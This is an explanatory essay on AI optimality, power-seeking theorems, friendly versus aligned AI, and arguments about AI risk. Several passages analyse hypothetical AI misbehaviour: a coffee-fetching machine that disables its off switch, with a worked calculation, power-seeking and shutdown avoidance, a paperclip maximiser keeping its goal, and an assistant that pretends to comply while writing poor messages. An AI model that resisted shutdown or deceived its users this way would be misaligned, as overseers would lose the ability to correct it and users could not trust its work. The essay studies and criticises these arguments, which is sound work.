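A system that doesn't know the probabilities has to learn them while it acts. Researchers then often measure its regret against the best policy for its actual environment. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (2026) defines the *optimality gap* as the difference between the best policy's expected reward from a given point on and that of the agent's own policy. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if this gap shrinks to zero in the long run, even if the agent had a disastrous start.

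*Pareto optimality* applies when there are several measures and no agreed way to weigh them. An option is Pareto optimal if no other option is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Suppose one flight costs 80 euros and takes 14 hours, a second costs 140 and takes 3, and a third costs 150 and takes 5. The third is not Pareto optimal, because the second is cheaper and faster, but the first two are. The traveller's flight with the nine-hour stopover was Pareto optimal too, if it was the only one at the lowest fare.

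### AIXI and the choice of reference machine

In 2000 Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a theoretical agent that starts with no specific knowledge of its surroundings. It considers every program that could be generating its observations and rewards, gives shorter programs more weight, and discards those that contradict what it has seen. It then takes the action with the highest expected total reward across the remaining programs. Suppose two programs remain. In one, which is 10 bits long, only the left lever gives a reward of 1. In the other, which is 12 bits long, only the right lever does. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI expects a reward of 0.8 from the left lever and 0.2 from the right. It pulls the left lever, and if it gets no reward, it discards the shorter program and pulls the right lever.

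According to *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin, Hutter, Legg and colleagues, 2026), AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments, with simpler environments given more weight. Another agent may still do better in a particular environment. For example, *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that nobody should want to ride in a self-driving car operated by AIXI, because Google's system starts out knowing about roads and AIXI does not. It is also impossible for any computer to run AIXI exactly.

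Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, with each environment as a separate measure. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that every policy is Pareto optimal across all computable environments, so the result doesn't distinguish AIXI. If a rival does better than a given policy in some environment, the two must at some point act differently after the same history. Some computable environment reproduces this history, then gives a reward of 1 forever for the given policy's action and 0 forever for any other. The rival does worse there, so it can't be at least as good everywhere. By this standard, a booking agent that always buys the most expensive ticket is Pareto optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) extends the proof to policies that choose partly at random.

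Leike and Hutter's other main result concerns the reference machine, the computer whose programs determine which environments count as simple. For any computable policy, they construct a machine that makes AIXI stick to that policy unless its expected future reward is already very low. With this machine, AIXI gives a lot of weight to a world that looks normal while AIXI follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once AIXI deviates. They call the resulting weights a *dogmatic prior*.

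Suppose AIXI gives this world about 99 per cent of the weight. Even if a deviation would earn the maximum reward of 1 in every other world, its expected value is only about 0.01. AIXI will therefore keep to the policy as long as the policy's expected reward is higher than that. Because it never deviates, it never gets evidence that the threat was empty. In one example, AIXI must predict a sequence of zeros and ones, and a dogmatic prior makes it follow a policy that gets only a third of them right, whereas random guessing would get half.

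AIXI is the most intelligent agent by Legg and Hutter's measure if AIXI and the measure use the same reference machine. If they use different ones, AIXI can score close to the minimum, and a policy of doing nothing can score close to the maximum. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence. "AIXI is the most intelligent agent" is therefore incomplete in the same way as "waiting is optimal".

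Nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine, so a defender can't easily dismiss these machines as contrived, though Leike and Hutter agree that they look unnatural. A definition could require that a natural machine and some standard machine each be able to simulate the other with a short program, but somebody would still have to choose the standard machine.

Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of machine may matter in practice. In pure prediction, a different machine adds only a limited number of errors, but an agent that learns only about the actions it takes has no such guarantee. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that making AIXI explore more can help, but exploration has its own problems. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that does well in the long run on any machine, but only by trying actions that it expects to be extremely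 harmful or dangerous. An agent can also close the gap between its policy and the optimal one by falling into a trap, because no policy can do better from there.

### Optimality with limited thinking

Unlike AIXI, real systems have limited time to compute. Herbert Simon, an economist and one of the founders of AI, argued in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment* (1956) that living things *satisfice*, meaning they stop searching once they find an option that is good enough. A satisficing booking agent might take the first flight under 150 euros that lands before ten in the evening. It doesn't need probabilities or a list of every flight, but somebody has to set the threshold.

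One could try to find the best threshold by comparing the time it takes to check another flight with the money it would probably save. But that calculation also takes time, and so does deciding how long to spend on it. Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian avoid this regress in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) by asking which program is best instead of which action is best. A program is *bounded-optimal* if no other program on the same machine would do better, on average, in the environments it will face. The program doesn't have to work out that it is the best one. Suppose a thorough program finds cheaper flights than a crude one, but takes an hour on a slow computer, by which time half of those flights have sold out. If the crude program answers in a minute, it may be the better program for that computer, though the thorough one may be better on a faster computer.

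Psychologists apply a similar idea to people. In *Resource-Rational Analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths recommend that researchers identify the problem a mental process solves, state which procedures the mind could use and what resources each requires, and derive the one that best balances results against the resources used. They then compare its predictions with what people do and revise their assumptions if necessary. This can make apparent mistakes look sensible. For example, people who estimate a quantity by starting from an arbitrary number and adjusting it often stop too soon, which may be reasonable if further adjustment takes more effort than the extra accuracy is worth.

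If researchers can freely revise their assumptions about an agent's limits, they can make any behaviour count as optimal, just as they can write a utility function that a falling rock maximises. A man who always buys the first plane ticket he sees counts as choosing optimally if they assume that looking at a second would take 50 euros' worth of effort. That claim is informative only if they measure the effort separately, for example by how much he must be paid to read another page of flights, and then use the measurement to predict something new. If he still takes the first ticket when looking further could save him 500 euros, the explanation has failed.

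### Optimal results and optimising processes

A system can produce optimal results without optimising anything. For example, a chess program can play perfectly with seven or fewer pieces on the board by looking up its moves in a table, because all the calculation took place when somebody built the table. A system can also optimise and fall short of the optimal result, as a chess program might if it searched through a million positions and still lost.

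*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) defines an *optimiser* as a system that internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A bottle cap is good at keeping water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designers did the search for a good shape. In machine learning, the training procedure is an optimiser, but the network it produces may be either an optimiser or a collection of rules that worked in training.

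In *The Ground of Optimization* (2020), Alex Flint calls a physical system an *optimising system* if it tends to move from a wide range of starting states towards a much smaller set of target states, even when disturbed. A ball that rolls to the bottom of a valley qualifies, and so does a thermostat together with its room and heater. Neither is an optimiser under Hubinger et al.'s definition, which requires an internal search.

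Flint's definition helps to predict whether a disturbance will stop a system from reaching its target. Hubinger and his co-authors wanted to know whether a trained network might search for ways to achieve an objective that its developers never chose. Good performance alone can't show whether it does. Genewein and colleagues think it is still an open question how far reinforcement learning teaches language models to make decisions internally.

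### Theorems about optimal policies and power

The gap between optimal policies and trained systems matters for a well-known set of theorems about power. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, wanted to know whether fears of power-seeking machines have a mathematical basis or come from treating machines as people. They define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals:

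Power(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

To calculate the power of a state s, one takes the best total reward available from s, subtracts the reward R(s) for already being there, and averages over many possible reward functions. The factor in front of the average keeps the result finite. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, a state that the agent can never leave has a power of 1/2. If the agent can either stay where it is or move to one other state and stay there, its current state has a power of 2/3, because the better of two random rewards is higher on average than a single one.

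The theorems concern which actions are optimal for "most" reward functions. A later paper, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022), illustrates the idea with Pac-Man. Suppose Pac-Man can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and reach either a cherry or an apple. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these three outcomes in six ways. Death gets the 10 in two of them, so staying alive is optimal in the other four. Under certain conditions on the layout of an environment, Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function, at least as many ways of rearranging its rewards favour the choice with more options as favour the one with fewer. Shutdown usually leaves an agent with no options, so optimal policies tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies also tend to accumulate resources at the expense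 of others.

These results do not transfer directly to trained systems. The theorems assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and a policy that is exactly optimal. Turner and colleagues admit that even superhuman trained policies are rarely exactly optimal, although they expect their main conclusions to generalise. A trained policy may also pursue something other than its reward, as the CoinRun agent did when it ran past the coin. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), therefore applies the prediction to policies only insofar as they optimise the reward they were trained on.

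The word "most" is also a problem. It refers to a count of the rearrangements of a reward function, but developers don't pick one at random. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, gives the example of a man choosing whether to help an old lady across the road or rob her. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of rearrangements of his values that favour a crime, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

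Thorstad also imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there. If we accept this conclusion, developers have an easy way to make agents harmless. One could reply that a sensible agent would treat all those states as much the same, but this would also undermine the original argument, which relied on counting states. The example shows that the theorem's result depends partly on how we divide the world into states, though it gives no reason to expect that a trained agent would accept being shut down.

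Turner and Tadepalli tried to close the first gap by replacing optimality with *retargetability*. Roughly, a decision procedure is retargetable if, whenever its settings make it choose from the smaller of two sets of outcomes, rearranging those settings would make it choose from the larger one. Many imperfect procedures meet this condition, but a procedure that always makes the same choice does not. They suggest that more capable training methods will be more retargetable because developers can direct them at more tasks.

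This removes the need for perfect policies, but the result is still a count of settings. It also applies to a Pac-Man who picks one of the three outcomes at random, since he survives two times in three. By the paper's definition, he "tends to seek power", although his choice has nothing to do with power. To show that a trained system seeks power in the ordinary sense, we would need evidence that its behaviour changes when power stops being useful.

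According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar argued formally in 2023 that an agent is likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation if it has learned one of the goals compatible with its training. This condition fits trained systems better than exact optimality does, but it still assumes that the agent has learned a goal and acts on it. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) finds some truth in the idea that power is useful for many goals, but says the idea often fails to predict what an agent will do, because none of the agent's options clearly gives it more power than the others. Tarsney expects the idea to be more predictive for agents that have a chance of gaining near-absolute power.

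### What a claim of optimality has to name

Someone who calls a decision optimal should state the objective, the options, the information available, and the time and computation needed to decide. If the decision involves risk, they should say whether they are judging it by its average result, its worst case or its regret. Someone who calls a system optimal should also specify the environments, and say whether they mean that it gets the best possible results, that it runs the best program for its hardware, or only that it optimises.

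| Claim | Thermostat | Chess engine | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its results are the best possible | Nearly, if only the temperature counts and it has only a switch | Only in positions that people have solved | Depends on what counts as a good trip |
| Its program is the best for its hardware | Perhaps, since the task needs so little computing | Probably not, since new versions keep beating old ones on the same computer | Unknown, and unlikely |
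| It searches for options that score well | No | Yes, except when it looks up a move | It may compare flights in writing; what happens inside the model is unclear |
| It steers towards a result despite disturbances | Yes, together with the room and heater | Yes, against a weaker opponent | Sometimes, as when it works around a broken page |

Whether a system is optimal also depends on whose objective it serves. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) notes that the law expects a human agent to be loyal to the person they act for and to avoid conflicts of interest, and finds that the computer scientist's idea of an agent lacks these duties. A program that earns its maker a commission on every booking could be optimal for the company and poor for the traveller. The company could replace a promise of the optimal trip with a statement that its program found the lowest fare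 among four airlines at noon today, for flights without an overnight stop, and ignored commissions.

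## What is friendly AI, and is it the same as aligned AI?

A friendly AI, in the technical sense, is an AI whose actions benefit people and don't harm them, whatever its manners. A booking program that greets a traveller by name and wishes him a lovely holiday is not friendly in this sense if it leaves a nine-hour stopover out of its summary.

The term "friendly AI" comes from Yudkowsky's early work on the dangers of AI. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction to the idea, describes such an AI as "nice rather than hostile". In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) applies the term more precisely to systems that can make plans in the real world, perhaps with far more than human intelligence. He says it implies only outward behaviour that a person would roughly call friendly, not a copy of the human instinct for friendship.

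He gives no complete list of this behaviour, because the friendly action often depends on the facts. In his example, two parties who both want fewer accidents quarrel over which side of the road is safer to drive on. A friendly traffic controller would use whichever side is actually safer. Ideally, it would also do the right thing even if its programmers had defined "friendly" badly, so it needs a standard that doesn't depend only on their opinions.

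Yudkowsky proposed to find that standard by combining the preferences of all human beings. If everyone wants the solar system for himself, those wishes conflict and largely cancel out. Wishes for a fair deal for everybody are compatible, so they add up. The standard had to be at least as clear as existing human agreement. He thought, for instance, that probably at least 95 per cent of people would call it unfriendly to exterminate humanity to solve the Riemann hypothesis.

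### Coherent extrapolated volition

Three years later, Yudkowsky (2004) made a more detailed proposal in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. The paper starts with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and has to choose between two boxes. Fred guesses that the diamond is in box A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's *decision* is box A and his *volition* is box B, and that handing him box A would not really help him.

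A friendly AI, on this proposal, should begin by working out the volition of humankind. It would predict what people would want if they changed in certain ways, and then compare the results:

1. They know more. Fred learns where the diamond is.
2. They think faster and better. Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would, after another week's thought, prefer a simple method that needs three ropes and a teddy bear.
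3. They become more like the people they wish they were. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve and says it is to protect others, but really he hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred is never a reason to kill. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so the killing is not part of his volition.
4. They grow up further in one another's company, because people form their views partly by arguing with other people.
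5. The AI looks for wishes that *cohere*, meaning that many people share them strongly and few strongly oppose them.

The last step weighs how strong and clear preferences are, as well as how many people share them, so a weak, confused preference of 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10 per cent. An extrapolation also counts for less if it is unpredictable, if it contradicts itself, or if the present Fred could not understand it even after a long explanation. Yudkowsky wanted such doubts to weaken reasons for doing something more than reasons for preventing something. For example, if our remote future selves would probably treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't grasp, the AI should perhaps stop people from destroying cheesecakes, but it shouldn't fill everyone's life with them. If human wishes turned out to be too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should call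 a programmer or shut down.

All this was only a starting procedure, which humanity's extrapolated volition could replace. Yudkowsky later decided that even the rules for weighing agreement might not belong in the procedure, because they could make a bad start too hard to correct.

This kind of AI might never talk to anyone. Yudkowsky thought people should work out their own philosophies, so an AI that argued with them or showed them its reasoning would hurt them. He wanted one that would "shut up and help".

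### Why should people's volitions agree?

*Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who hopes to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a very large random pattern in a mathematical game will eventually die out. If learning can give people such different aims, more learning may make their aims differ even more.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) develops this worry. People with very different moral views agree today that health and wealth are good, but partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. With much more powerful technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss in which people have hardly any preferences left, which the second would consider a disaster. People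 also have reasons to conform. The Mormon Church, for example, gave up polygamy in 1890 under pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. And people have done little moral reflection so far, so views that are close together now may end up very far apart after much more of it.

These arguments are reasons not to assume that people would agree about everything. But Forethought asks whether most people would come to pursue the correct view of what is good, and Yudkowsky's proposal needs less than that. If people agreed only that they did not want to die in a plague, the AI could prevent the plague and leave the rest to them. Disagreement would therefore limit how much the AI could do. The objection becomes more serious if the AI must act on a question that divides people, or if somebody has to decide how much agreement is enough.

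Agreement could also be dangerous. Yudkowsky considered what might happen if only 20 per cent of people turned out to be nice. The other 80 per cent might adopt a rule that lets anyone with a computer create and torture conscious beings, since this would not harm the people who approved it. He admitted that his proposal did not rule this out. He refused to build in a list of rights because he expected at least three of any ten he wrote down to be wrong. He suggested instead that a "Last Judge" might look at the predicted outcome and have the power to switch the AI off.

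But the judge would have to use some standard, presumably one that people hold now, and Yudkowsky saw that this was a problem. Many Americans in 1800 would have been horrified by America in 2000, and a judge from 1800 might have prevented the end of slavery. A judge with a veto protects us from terrible outcomes only by also giving present opinion some power to block later moral improvement.

### Babysitters, gunmen and friends

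Adam Keiper and Ari Schulman attack the whole project in *The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence* (The New Atlantis, 2011). They take Yudkowsky to define a friendly being as one that does what people ask, causes no involuntary pain, death, bodily change or violation of someone's personal environment, and tries to prevent these harms when it sees them. They then imagine a robot babysitter whose charge asks for ice cream, which is fattening but may be the only thing that will cheer him up. In a second case, a gunman is about to shoot somebody, and an armed robot can stop him only by shooting him first. Either choice allows one of the forbidden harms. Keiper and Schulman argue that better predictions would not settle what the robot should do, because people disagree about how to value the outcomes.

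This is a strong objection to any fixed list of harms. Yudkowsky had rejected such lists himself, and extrapolated volition is an attempt to get the valuations from people instead. But the gunman case is awkward for that proposal too, because the victim dies if people's volitions disagree about whether to shoot and the AI holds back, as it is supposed to.

They also argue that an AI could not understand human longings unless it had longings of its own, and that a being without longings like ours "cannot be our friend". That may be true of friends, but Yudkowsky had said that his term does not refer to human friendship. He needs an AI that can predict what people would want. It is an open question whether a system without longings could do that well enough in hard cases.

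### Can an agent's values be both given and its own?

Bruiger thinks the idea of programming human values into an AI is "either trivial or contradictory". It is trivial for a tool, which already reflects its programmer's values, and contradictory for an autonomous agent, which has values of its own.

The word "trivial" is hard to accept, because an AI can fail to serve its developers' values even when those values are not in dispute. In Yudkowsky's example, developers train an AI to make people smile, and it ends up covering the solar system with tiny smiley faces. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin failed in the same way, but harmlessly.

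The claim about autonomous agents depends on whether an agent's values can be its own if they came from somebody else. Suppose a woman is honest because her parents taught her to be. We would normally say that the honesty is her own if she keeps to it when nobody could catch her, and still approves of it after considering where she got it. Bruiger accepts that adults pass on values to children in a limited way, and in his later essay on alignment he suggests that an AI might learn values as a child does. He objects that nobody could guarantee that it would keep them. This is a good reason to worry, but the risk of failure doesn't make it contradictory to try to give an autonomous AI values.

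Bruiger also argues that a true agent's only final goal is its own existence, so friendliness would always come second. But people have died for their children, and sometimes for strangers, which suggests that even creatures shaped by natural selection can value something more than survival. Bruiger further argues that people can sometimes override their conditioning, and that a superintelligence could do so more easily. But being able to abandon its values doesn't mean it would want to. Yudkowsky points out that a system which maximises a fixed utility function would not let anyone tamper with that function. If advanced AI works like this, it will keep its values whether they are good or slightly wrong.

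Bruiger is right about control, because an agent that acts on its own values may refuse orders, even from the people who gave it those values. This is a fault if they wanted an obedient system, but not necessarily if they wanted a friendly one.

### Intent alignment, beneficial machines and safety

Many researchers now say "aligned" where Yudkowsky said "friendly". Some preferred the new word because "friendly" suggested that the only problem was choosing good values, when it may be just as hard to make a powerful system reliably pursue any chosen aim. But "aligned" soon took on several meanings too.

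The AI researcher Paul Christiano gives one of the narrowest definitions of alignment in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*. An AI is aligned with an operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". This is often called *intent alignment*. It doesn't require the AI to succeed, or even to be right about what the operator wants. A booking agent that chooses early flights because it wrongly believes the traveller likes them is still aligned with him. Intent alignment also doesn't require the operator to want anything good, so an intent-aligned AI is friendly in Yudkowsky's sense only if its operator's wishes are friendly too.

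In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano explains alignment as an AI trying to do what "you" want. His example of misalignment is an AI whose goals conflict with humanity's because it wants as many paperclips as possible. Whether "you" means one operator or everybody matters a great deal in most everyday uses of AI, but it hardly matters in this example because nobody wants a world of paperclips.

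Stuart Russell, the textbook author, prefers the term *beneficial* machines. Bruiger sets out Russell's three principles: the machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as far as possible, it starts out uncertain about what they are, and its ultimate evidence about them is human behaviour. This uncertainty gives the machine a reason to check whether its plan is acceptable, which a machine certain of its objective would lack. Bruiger objects that people behave inconsistently, and that learning the preferences of all humanity would be far harder than learning one person's.

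*Value alignment* can mean agreement with any of the six targets Gabriel distinguishes, from a user's instructions to moral principles. *Safe* usually means unlikely to cause serious harm, so a program that does nothing may be very safe. *Obedient* means that the system does what its user tells it to.

An example can show how "friendly" and "aligned" differ in meaning. Suppose the owner of an online casino asks an AI assistant to write messages that will win back customers who deleted the app after heavy losses. The messages are legal, and some of the customers will lose their savings.

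| | Writes the best messages it can | Refuses and explains why | Pretends to try, but writes dull messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient to the owner | Yes | No | No, though it looks obedient |
| Intent-aligned with the owner | Yes | No, given what he wants now | No |
| Beneficial, if the customers' preferences count too | Probably not | Probably | Perhaps, but it deceives the owner |
| Aligned with a moral rule against exploiting addiction | No | Yes | Yes, but it breaks any rule against lying |
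| Safe for the customers | No | Yes, as far as this assistant goes | Safer, if the messages fail |

An incompetent assistant might try its hardest but write messages so bad that no customers come back. It would be obedient and intent-aligned, and the customers would be safe by luck.

The owner might also be ashamed of his plan in a year, and refusing could then serve what he would want on reflection. But an assistant should be careful with this reasoning. Yudkowsky thought that a human helper should not go beyond what a friend would readily agree to, because people are bad at guessing others' deeper wishes and too eager to interfere in their lives "for their own good".

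### Evidence of alignment

AI companies' findings often concern only one of these senses. Huang and colleagues often found helpfulness in Claude's replies, but the casino owner would have wanted a helpful AI too. OpenAI claims that Astra asks better questions. That would be relevant to Russell's proposal, because an uncertain machine should ask questions, but it wouldn't show whose preferences Astra would follow if the user's conflicted with a stranger's.

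Neither finding shows whether a model is trying to do what its user wants or only what a grader will approve of. The experiment by Højmark and colleagues is better evidence about intent alignment because it made those two aims conflict. But a model that always did what its user wanted would still have written the casino's messages.

### Towards whom, in which respect, and who judges

"Friendly" and "aligned" describe a relation between a system and a person or group, so a writer who uses either word should say which person or group they mean. The casino's assistant could be aligned with the owner, the company that built it, the customers, or humanity as a whole. The writer should also say in which respect the system is aligned, since following someone's instructions, trying to do what they want and doing them good don't always go together. Finally, the writer should say who judges whether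 the system is aligned. The owner could judge whether the assistant followed his instructions, but he would be a poor judge of whether it was good for his customers.

The company that built the assistant might say that the assistant follows the owner's lawful instructions, refuses to write to people who have asked him to leave them alone, and leaves doubtful cases to the company's staff. A customer could object that the staff work for a firm the casino pays, and ask for an independent judge.

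## Which arguments about AI risk turn on a word with two meanings?

Hardly anyone would accept the argument that a chess engine is an agent, agents have interests, and therefore a chess engine has interests. The two senses of "agent" are only a few words apart, so the equivocation is easy to notice. In writing about AI risk, the two senses of a word may be a chapter apart, which makes the equivocation much easier to miss. One way to find it is to number the premises, give the doubtful word the same sense in all of them, and check whether the premises are still believable and the conclusion still follows.

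### Intelligence and the orthogonality thesis

Writers on AI risk distinguish *final* goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, from *instrumental* goals, which it pursues as a means to something else. If a traveller's final goal is to see his sister in Lisbon, buying a ticket is an instrumental goal. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) argues that we can infer very little about an agent's final goals from its intelligence. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". For example, a highly intelligent AI could have counting the grains of sand on a beach as its only final goal.

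The name "orthogonality thesis" comes from geometry. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph, with a possible agent at almost every point. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple system might not have enough memory for a very complicated goal, and a mind with a strong desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, say that the standard argument for an AI catastrophe combines this thesis with a prediction:

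1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people could not control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk to the survival of humanity.

Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only by reading "intelligence" differently in each. In premise 1 they take it to mean *general* intelligence, since people usually explain superintelligence as much more of the intelligence humans have, in nearly every field. In premise 2 they take it to mean *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find good means to a given goal. Bostrom says he means something like "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

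They then test the argument using one sense of "intelligence" throughout. If the word means general intelligence, premise 2 becomes doubtful. People can reflect on their goals and change them for ethical reasons. For example, someone whose parents raised her to count grains of sand might later question whether it was worth doing. An AI that far exceeds people in every field should also be able to reflect on its goals and change them.

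If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence, they think premise 1 is doubtful. Programs already play the board game Go far better than any person, but they are no threat because they consider only the board. A dangerous program would have to consider more than that and realise, for instance, that it can't win if somebody turns it off. They ask why a program that can realise this couldn't also realise that some things are more important than winning at Go. They find it arbitrary to allow the first thought and exclude the second.

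Their own illustration suggests an answer. A foot soldier looks for good ways to carry out his orders, while a general has to keep redefining the problem and may give up a battle to win the war. The general takes a much wider view than the soldier, but she gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, so taking a wider view of the means is different from questioning the end.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that the instrumental sense is enough for both premises. He agrees that a superintelligent AI could think any thought that a person can. But suppose an AI's goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, and it considers protecting ecosystems instead. It would judge both goals by the number of paperclips, because that is the standard it has. Switching would normally mean fewer paperclips,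 so it would not switch.

He describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first AI rewrites its own goal, and promises 10¹⁷ paperclips if the first AI agrees. The first AI accepts because giving up its goal is now the best way to get paperclips.

So there is a reason for the line that Müller and Cannon call arbitrary. The thought "I can't win if somebody turns me off" changes a Go program's estimate of its chances of winning, but the thought "some things are more important than Go" does not. Similarly, a swindler may understand exactly what his victims consider wrong and use this only to avoid suspicion.

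Häggström's reply is weaker when applied to real systems. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why such a clever AI couldn't see that ecosystems were worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if the AI changed its goal for that reason, its final goal had never been paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found something worthier to do. This makes it true by definition that a paperclip maximiser would not be persuaded, but it doesn't show whether developers will build a paperclip maximiser or an AI that would drop paperclips for something worthier. A trained network also has no written statement of its final goal, and it may not have a final goal at all.

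Bostrom also reads "better" as "better by the AI's own standard", and acknowledges that this could be challenged if *moral realism* were true, meaning that there were moral facts independent of anyone's goals. An AI that understood such facts might have to act on them. He replies that an AI could be superb at prediction and planning and still lack whatever faculty it takes to grasp moral facts fully. He compares it to a man imagined by the philosopher Derek Parfit, who cares about all his future pains except those that fall on a Tuesday, and would choose agony on Tuesday over a slight ache on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at planning. It may be impossible to build the planning ability without the moral faculty, but we would have to discover this by studying minds, because neither definition of "intelligence" settles the question.

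*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that the thesis separates intelligence from values when the two belong together. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But this suggests only that intelligence comes with some values, not that those values are kind, since an animal such as a wolf uses its intelligence for its own benefit.

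A more serious problem is the phrase "in principle". Premise 2 is that a superintelligent AI *could* have a terrible goal, but the conclusion is about risk, which depends on how likely this is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises writers for sliding from the modest claim to a stronger one, and suggests this may have exaggerated the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom says in a footnote that the orthogonality thesis concerns what is logically possible, and separately claims that it would probably be easier to build an AI that values only the digits of pi than one that values human welfare.

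With "intelligence" in the instrumental sense throughout and the missing premise added, the argument becomes:

1. People may build an AI that is far better than they are at achieving goals in the world at large, and they could not then control it.
2. Being good at achieving goals does not guarantee having good ones.
3. The methods that developers use could well give such an AI a goal that is disastrous for people.
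4. So such an AI would pose an existential risk.

This version survives Müller and Cannon's objection. It also shows that the orthogonality thesis proves little by itself, because someone can accept premise 2 and think premise 3 very unlikely. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin is some evidence for premise 3, since it learned something its developers did not intend, but it was a small network in a simple game. Müller and Cannon accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

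### Planning and the off switch

Bostrom thinks we can predict some of an AI's behaviour even if we know almost nothing about its final goal. His *instrumental convergence thesis* is that some instrumental goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. He discusses five: staying in existence, keeping the same final goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources.

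Even an AI with a modest final goal may keep using more resources. Suppose an AI only has to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the one before, but the AI will continue unless it has something better to do by its own standard.

The idea owes a lot to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who warned in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a chess-playing robot would resist being turned off, copy itself onto other machines and seize resources unless its designers took special precautions. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), he argues more simply that a robot can't play chess while it is off, so a robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on.

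Bruiger thinks the thesis rests on an unstated assumption that the machine is an agent in his sense, a self-maintaining system with a stake in its survival. He sees all the supposedly instrumental goals as aspects of self-maintenance. He says the fact that a machine can't pursue a goal after being switched off doesn't mean it will act to stay on. In his view, the machine has no concept of its existence, and it would need a further instruction to let nothing obstruct its task, which he calls a missing step in the logic.

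The best reply to him is an example from Stuart Russell, which he quotes and rejects. A sufficiently intelligent machine with the objective of fetching coffee will understand that it will fail if somebody switches it off on the way. It therefore has a reason to disable its off switch, even though nobody built in a desire to survive.

Suppose this machine is comparing two plans. If it goes straight to the kitchen, there is a 0.2 chance that somebody will switch it off, so it succeeds with probability 0.8. If it disables the switch first, nobody can stop it, but the delay creates a 0.05 chance that the coffee will run out, so it succeeds with probability 0.95. A program that picks the plan with the better chance of getting coffee will disable the switch. Whether the machine is on matters to the calculation only because it affects that chance, just as whether the kitchen door is open does.

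Written out in full, the argument is:

1. The system compares plans by how well it expects them to achieve its objective, and carries out the best one.
2. It can predict that somebody may switch it off and that it would then fail.
3. It has some way of preventing this.
4. Prevention gains more than it costs, measured by the objective.
5. So the system will try to prevent people from switching it off.

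Bruiger is right that short versions of the argument leave something out, because premise 1 is not true of every machine with a task. A thermostat does not compare plans, and neither does a coffee machine that runs through a fixed series of movements. But a system can satisfy premise 1 without caring whether it survives, as route-planning software does. Choosing the plan with the best chance of success already includes the "further instruction" that Bruiger demands.

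The chess engine satisfies premise 1 but not premises 2 and 3, because it can only predict board positions and make moves. Müller and Cannon question how a game-playing program could start thinking about the rest of the world, and this is therefore a fair objection to Omohundro's robot. The objection is much weaker against a language-model agent, which has learned from text that computers stop when people turn them off. Whether the agent satisfies premise 3 depends on what its tools let it do.

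Premise 4 is why resistance isn't inevitable. Russell calls disabling the switch a "necessary subgoal", which is too strong. If the chance of somebody pressing the switch were only 0.01, going straight to the kitchen would succeed with probability 0.99, and the machine would leave the switch alone. Russell's proposal, a machine that is uncertain about people's preferences, could also help, because such a machine might treat an attempt to switch it off as a sign that its plan was wrong.

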